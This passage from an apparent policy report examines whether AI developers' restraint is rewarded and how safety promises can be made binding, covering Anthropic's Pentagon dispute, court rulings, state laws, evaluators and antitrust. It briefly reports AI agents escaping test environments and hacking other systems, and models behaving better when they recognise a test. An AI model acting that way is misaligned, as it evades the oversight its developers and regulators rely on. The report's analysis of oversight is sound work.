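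None of these explanations rules out reciprocation. Threatened laws and shared incidents may have made each company more willing to hold back, and the others' statements may have made it feel safer to say so. The delay will be a better test than the September replies because it gives rivals a few weeks in which they could gain on Anthropic. A rival that brings forward a training run or launch to use that time will be exploiting Anthropic's restraint. If a rival postpones a run despite having no safety problem of its own to fix, that would be the first clear case of one company slowing down to match another.

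## Whether restraint wins customers, staff and regulators

Restraint could benefit an AI company even if rivals don't reciprocate, as long as customers, staff or regulators reward it. These groups can praise restraint without giving anything up, so their actions are better evidence than their statements.

### What customers say and what they pay

In the earlier price market, human review cost 6 per unit and paid for itself only if customers were willing to pay 5.25 more. Most surveys about AI don't measure what people would pay. In December 2023 the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers about AI in customer service, but didn't ask what they would pay for service without it. 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI, and 53% would consider moving to a competitor over it.

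People who are asked in a survey how much they would pay tend to overstate it. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues pooled 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. The median stated amount was 1.35 times the real one, and in some studies the gap was far larger. At that ratio, customers would have to offer about 7.1 in a survey before the company could count on 5.25, and 7.1 is more than the review costs.

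Sales of other ethical products suggest that some buyers will pay more for them and others won't. In a 2015 study, Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested Fair Trade labels on two coffees in 26 American grocery stores. The label alone raised sales by almost 10%. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose by 8%, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% when its price rose by 9%. If AI customers are similar, a bank might pay for human review, while a customer who chose an agent for its low price would leave.

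Loud campaigns against a product are a poor guide to its sales. *Dream machine* (2026) describes calls to boycott the 2024 horror film *Late Night with the Devil* because it used three brief AI-generated images. The film still had a record opening for its distributor. However, audiences couldn't choose a slightly more expensive version without the images, so the case doesn't show how much extra they would have paid for one.

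A few companies have brought people back after automating their work. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which lowered quality. It began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. But it also kept automating, and by late 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

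In August 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that had followed its introduction of a voice bot. The bank admitted that it had misjudged whether it still needed the staff, and their union said that calls were increasing.

Neither company charged customers extra for the staff it brought back. Klarna was protecting its reputation for service, and the bank was correcting a staffing mistake. Both cases also involve staff who talk to customers. Customers notice when nobody answers the phone, but they may never learn whether anyone checked a payment before an AI agent made it. Business customers have the most reason to pay for such checks, because they lose money when the agent makes a mistake, but there is little public data on what they pay.

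### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

One large customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), did react to specific limits on how it could use AI. Anthropic was the first leading AI developer whose models US officials could use on classified networks. Its contracts with the department banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

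Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a later court opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. It said that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses.

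On the day of that meeting, Anthropic also released the safety policy that dropped its promise to pause. Within three days, it gave up that broad promise because keeping it might become too damaging, but kept its narrow military limits even though this immediately hurt the company. Keeping the promise to pause would have helped rivals overtake Anthropic, while the military limits still let it develop models at full speed.

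President Trump announced that all federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) cites experts who say the label normally applies to contractors from hostile countries. On 6 March, Hegseth's department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic also lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million.

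In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, so most customers were unaffected. He also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost until the department had replaced them. Booth reported that defence contractors were dropping Anthropic's technology, which for some was more than the designation required on Amodei's reading.

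OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon also cleared Elon Musk's xAI for classified systems. The Information later counted seven companies that had signed classified AI deals after the dispute.

Anthropic's technical lead gave it little protection. In March, insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called its AI vastly better for warfare than anything else on the market, and thought rivals might need months to come close. By mid-June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). In September the department said it had stopped using them.

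### Two courts disagree about the reason

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because it had relied on two different procurement laws. The San Francisco case covered the designation under the first law and the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The second case, before the federal appeals court in Washington, covered Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain under a 2018 law.

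| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Blocked the measures on 26 March | Refused in April to lift the exclusion |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Reason for the government's action | To punish public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

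Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco accepted that the government could stop buying from Anthropic but objected to the further penalties, DW reported in March. In August she wrote that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and that it could state no basis for believing the company would sabotage its own model.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court took the opposite view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. It also pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks government users wanted.

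By Schelling's reasoning, building a limit into the model makes the promise more credible, because the company can't quietly waive it. In this case, the built-in limit also helped the government argue that the product was unreliable.

The disagreement matters to other companies. If Lin is right, Anthropic lost a contract because of its limits, and its public criticism brought the rest of the punishment. A company that kept similar limits quietly might lose only the contract. If the appeals court is right, the limits alone were enough for the exclusion. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

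The exclusion remains in force for now. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who switched to Claude

Consumers reacted within a day. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that nearly four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. The table shows other changes in the United States, each compared with the previous day.

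| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, 1 March | −5% | +8% |

Claude's downloads doubled in two days, and on 2 March they passed ChatGPT's for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the Claude app rose 60% over the same two days, so some of the new users were paying.

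The effect on ChatGPT was smaller than the uninstall figure suggests. It had only 2% fewer daily users in the United States than a week earlier, so most of that weekend's fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Its mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so even a small share of its users switching would have been a large gain for Claude.

Claude was already growing before the refusal. It ranked 124th in Apple's US app store on 28 January and had climbed roughly 100 places by 22 February, although the dispute was in the news by then. Anthropic had also just released a feature that let people import their saved information from another chatbot.

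Claude's paying customers and consumer revenue grew about 75% between January and mid-May, and kept growing after the March spike, according to card payment data from about 28 million American consumers reported in The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). ChatGPT still kept a larger share of its new sign-ups than Claude did.

This explains little of Anthropic's total growth. InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, with about 85% coming from businesses. The other 15% would be about $7 billion of the May figure. If that part had grown by 75%, it would account for about $3 billion of the $38 billion increase, and only some of that $3 billion would come from people who switched because of the dispute.

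The cost so far also looks small next to that growth. The $200 million contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early March. But the insiders quoted by Axios thought a lasting blacklisting would cost the company tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years. An investment firm linked to Donald Trump Jr. also abandoned a plan to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic.

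Anthropic clearly lost the Pentagon's business because of the dispute. The dispute also seems to have caused most of the jump in Claude's downloads, since few other explanations fit the timing. But some of the new users were rejecting OpenAI rather than choosing a more restrained company. Downloads of Google's Gemini also rose by 9%, compared with the usual 2%, although Google had no part in the dispute. According to Fortune, critics accused OpenAI of opportunism because Sam Altman had supported Anthropic's stand before OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon. If no rival had signed so soon after Anthropic refused, the refusal might have won Anthropic far fewer customers.

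There are no figures on whether business customers came or stayed because of the refusal. It also did not keep AI out of the Pentagon, which found other suppliers.

### Whether staff spread good practices

Amodei gives no figures for his claim that rivals take more interest in a practice once recruits cite it, and he identifies the practice only as "X". He is also describing people who chose Anthropic. Even if the claim is right, a rival can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

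Some data on engineers' job moves are consistent with his account. In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire reported that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. It also found that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is too small to show much.

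These figures don't show why people moved. Investors valued Anthropic at about $380 billion early in 2026 and at nearly $965 billion by June, so engineers had a good financial reason to join, whatever they thought of its safety policy. A better test would be to ask candidates with offers from two companies what decided their choice, and then check whether the company they turned down changed anything.

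There is better evidence that staff can change their own employer's behaviour. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes the employee protest against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. After employees learned of the work in 2018, more than 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

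That success lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Google's withdrawal also didn't end the Pentagon's work. By 2026 the military's Maven system was running on Claude, which the Pentagon later removed.

Google and Amazon have kept their $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government despite protests by their staff. The contract bars them from halting services in response to boycott pressure. This is also a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it protects the customer against the companies' own employees.

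During the Pentagon dispute, some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI still kept its deal with the Pentagon.

A company that is losing recruits over a rival's better safety practices can copy the practices or pay more. Suppose it would have to pay each of its 1,000 researchers an extra $50,000 a year to stay at a less careful company, or $50 million a year in total. If outside evaluators cost $20 million, it is cheaper to let them in. But if delaying the next model by six weeks costs $200 million in lost sales, the company would rather raise salaries. Competition for staff should therefore spread inexpensive practices that recruits can see, and do much less to slow development. This fits what happened in autumn 2026, when rivals matched Anthropic more closely on inspection than on pace.

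### Holding back to avoid a stricter law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, sets out the standard model of how companies prevent regulation. Companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. People then decide whether to spend time and money organising and campaigning for a law. If companies have already done enough, a campaign is no longer worthwhile.

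Suppose a law would give the public safeguards worth 10 and a campaign for it would cost 4, so people would gain 6 by campaigning. If companies voluntarily provide safeguards worth 6, people do equally well without a campaign, and the companies avoid providing the other 4. If a series of AI accidents makes organising easier and the cost of a campaign falls to 1, companies have to provide 9 to prevent one. If a campaign would cost more than 10, companies don't need to provide any safeguards.

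Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases more where conservation groups had more members, which made a campaign a more serious threat. Maxwell and colleagues also give conditions under which voluntary action leaves both companies and the public better off, counting the savings from avoiding a political fight.

AI pledges fit this model less well. A factory that has installed filters will probably keep using them, but an AI company can drop a pledge when the campaign against the company weakens. The public can't easily tell whether a pledge is worth 6 or 2. And if a pledge prevents a law, every developer benefits, including those that promised nothing, so each has a reason to let others make the pledges.

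A company can also gain from a law that raises rivals' costs more than its own. Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out this idea in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Broadly, the company gains if the law raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the company's costs.

In the earlier price market, a rule that adds *a* to company A's cost per unit and *b* to company B's changes A's profit margin by

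(2*b* − 7*a*) / 15.

A therefore gains only if *b* is more than 3.5 times *a*. If the rule adds 2 to A's cost per unit and 10 to B's, A's profit rises from 3200 to about 3264.

By contrast, the rule adds nothing to the costs of a company that already follows it. If A reviews its agents' actions and B doesn't, A earns 2768. A law that makes B review too raises A's profit to 2888. So any company that adopts a safeguard and then asks for a law requiring it has a financial reason to want the law, whatever its motives. But A would have earned 3200 if neither company reviewed, so introducing review in order to lobby for it later would be a bad investment unless complying cost rivals far more than it cost A.

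### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's leading adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to seek regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules to its own benefit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He repeated the charge of capture in September 2026, after Amodei called for a slowdown.

*Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation on EconoTimes, lists several ways leading companies could profit from a slowdown. It might delay stricter legislation, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones, from catching up. The companies would also have time to earn back their spending, and a respectable explanation if their models stopped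 improving.

Large companies can afford standards that would be a burden for small ones. A $20 million inspection programme would cost 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Lawmakers can limit this effect by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law, which Anthropic supported, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the same programme would cost them less than 4% of revenue.

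Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them if they got in its way. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them, but Anthropic invited its own evaluators. They may soon apply for jobs at the company if they earn much less than the engineers they work beside, but if Anthropic's backers pay them as much as the engineers, they will depend on the people they are supposed to check. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal.

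METR's November reports partly answer Karpf. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's account of its own speed, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But METR still depends on voluntary access, so Karpf's argument for legal powers stands.

The critics also disagree with each other. Sacks feared that Anthropic wanted too much regulation, while Karpf thinks it wants rules weak enough for the industry to police itself.

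Amodei's request for a federal law makes it unlikely that he only wants to avoid regulation, but he could still be trying to raise rivals' costs. A required wait before a company uses its newest model for research would set a leading developer back a lot, since it has the most advanced model to withhold. But a limit on everyone's pace could also protect its lead. The details of the law will be better evidence of his motives than the general principles, particularly whether it restricts the leader most and whether a small newcomer can afford to comply.

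### Whether pledges earn leniency

In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its position on AI safety could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list every plausible risk in such filings, but Anthropic had already faced plenty of hostility, including the Pentagon dispute and a government order in June to shut down its two most powerful models over a disputed way of getting around their safeguards.

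The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed both companies and was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. By then both companies had pledged to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic had begun admitting them. The pledges evidently didn't end the investigation, though the FTC might have asked for more without them.

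Bloomberg reported on the 4th that the European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December. Both had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests, so the companies may have a defence unrelated to their pledges.

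In September, the White House chose a voluntary accord over immediate legislation, which could count as leniency. But Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown that month because he feared losing ground to China, so he had his own reasons to avoid strict rules.

Both investigations concern the two companies that made the most specific pledges about evaluators and had the best-known incidents. Regulators were almost certainly responding to the incidents. A fair test of whether pledges earn leniency would compare companies with similar incidents but different pledges, and no such pair exists yet. But both companies had themselves revealed some of what went wrong, and if others conclude that openness mainly attracts investigators, they will have less reason to report their own failures.

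## What makes a company's promise binding

Customers, staff and regulators may reward a company for holding back, but the company can still change its mind when going faster is more profitable. Schelling's house buyer got his price because he couldn't cancel his bet, the seller could see it, and going above that price would have cost him $5,000. We can likewise ask of any AI company's promise what stops the company from changing its mind, who can see a breach, and what the company would lose by it.

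### Policies and codes without penalties

A company that publishes a safety policy can also amend it. Anthropic's board did so in February 2026 when it dropped the promise to pause, which mainly hurt the company's reputation. That change was public because Anthropic announced it. An unannounced breach, such as skipping a test before a launch, would be much harder to spot, since companies mostly judge their own compliance.

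The White House accord of 29 September isn't much firmer. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an external auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. But the PYMNTS headline *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) suggests that it has no penalties.

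The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By the end of that decade, the American chemical makers' trade association had adopted a code called Responsible Care, which every member had to accept. It covered areas including pollution, plant safety and transport. Members assessed their own progress, and the association didn't expel those that lagged.

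Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the code in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic releases that plants had to report to the federal government rather than data from the programme itself. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, allowed for differences in size and line of business, and compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with worse pollution records were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that members could share in the industry's better reputation without improving their own performance.

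Comparing members with non-members would miss any improvement that the code inspired among non-members. The code seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to reduce pollution. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than similar plants elsewhere. In a second study, they found that the code cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion is obvious and expensive for the company, while a slow leak may go unnoticed and cost it little.

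In the mid-2000s, the association began requiring outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The accident study covers years before and after that change, from 1988 to 2010, so we can't tell from it how much the auditors added. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its releases, which doesn't guarantee that the releases fell.

Penalties may also affect who joins. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared several industry programmes in 2003 and found that a forestry programme that expelled members attracted cleaner companies. An AI code without penalties could instead appeal most to developers that need the good publicity.

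### Contracts with customers

A contract is harder to change than a policy because the customer has to agree to the change. Suppose a developer promises a bank that a person will approve every payment above $1,000 that the developer's AI agents make. If the contract gives the bank the approval records, the bank can see a breach and sue.

The cost of a breach is limited, though. American courts generally award what the customer lost and refuse to enforce clauses meant only to punish, so the developer can't make its promise more credible by agreeing to forfeit a sum far above any likely loss. The bank can also release the developer from the promise in return for a lower price, even if the review protected other people.

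Contracts can make promises of human oversight binding because customers care about mistakes in the products they buy. But a bank, for example, has little reason to demand that its supplier train the next model more slowly. I expect few customers to ask for that, so contracts can do little to slow AI development.

### Who controls the board

A company's ownership rules determine who can change its promises. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may not directly hold the company's stock, so they have less to gain from fast growth than investors do. The trust elects a majority of the board. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through a company owned by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore can't vote to make Anthropic speed up.

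The trust's power has no end date, but Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power. How hard an amendment is to pass also depends on whose shares count. If it needed 75% of the vote and the founders' shares were included, the founders would need only half of the remaining votes.

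The trustees choose directors, but they don't decide when a training run starts. The trust already existed when the board dropped the promise to pause, and it didn't prevent the change, though the trustees may have agreed with the decision.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts give wide discretion to directors who are informed and have no conflict of interest.

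Even clear legal control can fail in practice. OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

### Liability for misleading statements

A company can also break the law by describing its conduct falsely. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added that exemption late, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

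Investors in a listed company can sue too. Under US securities law, a company is liable for material misstatements in the documents for a share sale even if it didn't intend to mislead anyone. At Anthropic's June valuation of nearly $965 billion, a 1% fall in the share price would cost shareholders almost $10 billion. Investors could recover only part of such a loss, and only if they proved their case, but that could still be far more than any fine under SB 53.

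A company faces this kind of liability when its actions don't match its written promises. It can fix the mismatch by rewriting the promise. It also has a reason to keep its promises vague from the start, because courts often dismiss suits over vague aspirations. Whatever its reasons, Google DeepMind reduced its legal exposure when it softened its promise to put models on hold.

### State laws on safety frameworks

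California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the State Senate imposes the same duty, as does Illinois's SB 315. All three laws make some of a company's own promises legally binding, at least until the company rewrites those promises.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
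|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks from January 2028 |
| If a developer breaks its framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| If a developer changes its framework | Must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days | Must update it yearly, or sooner after a material change | Must update it yearly |
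| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, yearly from 2028 |

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty for breaking a framework, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* (Morrison Foerster) gives New York's penalties, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) covers the state's updating rule. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) covers Illinois's penalties and audits, and *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring) covers the later start for frameworks there.

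California's law does little to stop a developer from weakening its framework. No official has to approve the change, and the developer has up to 30 days after making it to explain why. A company that had put a promise to pause in its framework could drop the promise, as Anthropic did in February, if it published its reasons.

A company's important promises may not be in the document that the law covers. OpenAI and Anthropic both have separate documents showing how they comply with the new laws. A company could keep its compliance document modest and put its more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy. Breaking the voluntary policy might then carry no fine, unless the company had also misled people about it.

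Legislators in both California and New York started with a maximum fine of $10 million for a first violation and cut it to $1 million. At its annualised revenue of $47 billion in May, Anthropic took in that much about every 11 minutes. If a company would save $200 million by breaking a promise to delay a model, and had a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the breach unprofitable. The EU's limit of 3% of turnover would allow a fine of about $1.4 billion on revenue of $47 billion.

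The laws do more to expose breaches. The law firm ZwillGen explains that under SB 53, a developer can't stop certain employees from reporting serious dangers or violations, and Wilson Sonsini adds that those employees can sue if the company retaliates. Once Illinois audits begin, a developer must publish each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with secrets removed, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

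The state laws may not last in their current form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that they could conflict with an order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. But New York's financial regulator can write further rules, which could make that state's law stricter.

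### What outside inspectors need

Six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
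- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company can remove sensitive details, but only for a limited time and on limited grounds.
- The company can't punish evaluators for unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting their funding.
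- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The evaluators admitted so far meet these conditions unevenly. Accenture owns Anthropic's first named evaluator and also sells services based on Claude, which seems to conflict with the first condition. The third condition is also open to dispute, because Anthropic could defend its large cuts to METR's November report as protection for its intellectual property.

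Evaluators also need more than access, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with a desk and a company laptop may learn little without a definite claim to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) therefore proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. For example, an evaluator can check a claim that "monitoring software covers every internal agent" by looking for agents it misses, but a claim to be "developing AI responsibly" is too vague to check this way.

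The timing of evaluations also matters. Evaluators used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this couldn't have caught some recent incidents, which began much earlier in development. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it, which weakens the evidence from any test, as Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

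Some promises about pace are easier to check than others. An evaluator with the right records can see when a training run started, how much computing power went into research, and whether researchers used a new model during Anthropic's 14-day wait. Overall speed is much harder to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic had such a wide range that a similar investigation could easily miss a company breaking a promise to slow down by 20%.

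Inspectors can't observe what a company would have done without the promise. Old plans and budgets can help, but the company may have had several plans. An evaluator inside one company can't see whether rival companies are slowing down. If the evaluator finds a breach, it can publish the finding or tell the board, but it can't stop the training run.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

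In many race models, a conditional promise works better than a unilateral one. But a conditional promise between competitors can look like an agreement, and section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as deals to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as illegal per se, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the rule of reason, by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits.

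A joint pause could count as a restriction of output because companies would be agreeing to develop or sell less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk of this scheme depends on who makes the developers pause.

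| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each company signs with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor tells it to | Considerable, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help its defence |
| A law requires the pause | None |

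An agreement between competitors may break antitrust law even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, because the argument assumed that competition itself was harmful.

Four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google six days after the companies' leaders endorsed pacing in their September 2026 pledges (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that the same-day replies to Amodei formed part of an illegal agreement, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

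A quick public reply that reassures a rival could also help plaintiffs argue that there was an agreement. They would still have to show one, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar behaviour alone isn't enough. A developer that sees a rival postpone a training run and then independently postpones its own is probably safe. It takes a bigger risk if it announces that it will pause only if its rivals do. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for using a call with investors to invite its rival to end a price war.

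Other forms of cooperation are safer, such as sharing accident reports, methods for making models safe, and standards for testing them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that they may have avoided testing unreleased models partly for fear of antitrust scrutiny.

Felstead proposes amending a statute that already treats joint research projects more leniently but excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could extend the statute to pauses tied to a specific danger, provided they were temporary, public and open to review. Felstead also proposes an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on a 2015 law about cybersecurity threats. The Justice Department and the FTC could also restore the guidelines on cooperation that they withdrew in December 2024, or companies could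 ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

A broad antitrust exemption has powerful opponents. AI companies asked Congress and regulators for one that would let them coordinate a slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill, at least for a time (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

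Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. One recalled that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that limit competition. The worry is reasonable, since in the earlier price market both companies earned more when they softened competition, but neither became more careful. A law requiring a pause would avoid the antitrust problem, and legislators would set the terms instead of the companies.

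### How the devices rank

The table ranks the devices from most to least binding. This ranking is a judgement based mainly on whether a company can escape the promise by itself.

| Device | What stops a change of mind | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer contract | The customer's consent, until the contract ends | The customer, if it gets the records | The customer's losses |
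| 2. State framework law | Little beyond having to publish the change | Staff, the state and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
| 3. Liability for misleading statements | Nothing, if the company announces the change | Investors and regulators, often only after an investigation | Possibly billions for a listed company |
| 4. Ownership and board rules | Directors, and whoever elects them | Mostly insiders | Directors may lose their seats |
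| 5. Outside inspection | Nothing | Evaluators, and the public if they can publish | Mainly reputation |
| 6. Published policy or industry code | Nothing | Often only the company | Mainly reputation |

Contracts rank first only for promises to keep a product under human oversight. For promises about pace, state law ranks first, though only weakly, and inspection is more useful than its rank suggests because it can reveal breaches that the other devices punish.

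A company could combine several measures to make a promised delay more binding. It could put the delay in its legal framework, add a rule that any weakening takes effect only after six months' notice, and let evaluators check the training records. Dropping the delay without notice would then violate the framework and probably the law, though in California the fine would be at most $1 million per violation.

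## Restraint between states: arms control and the United States and China

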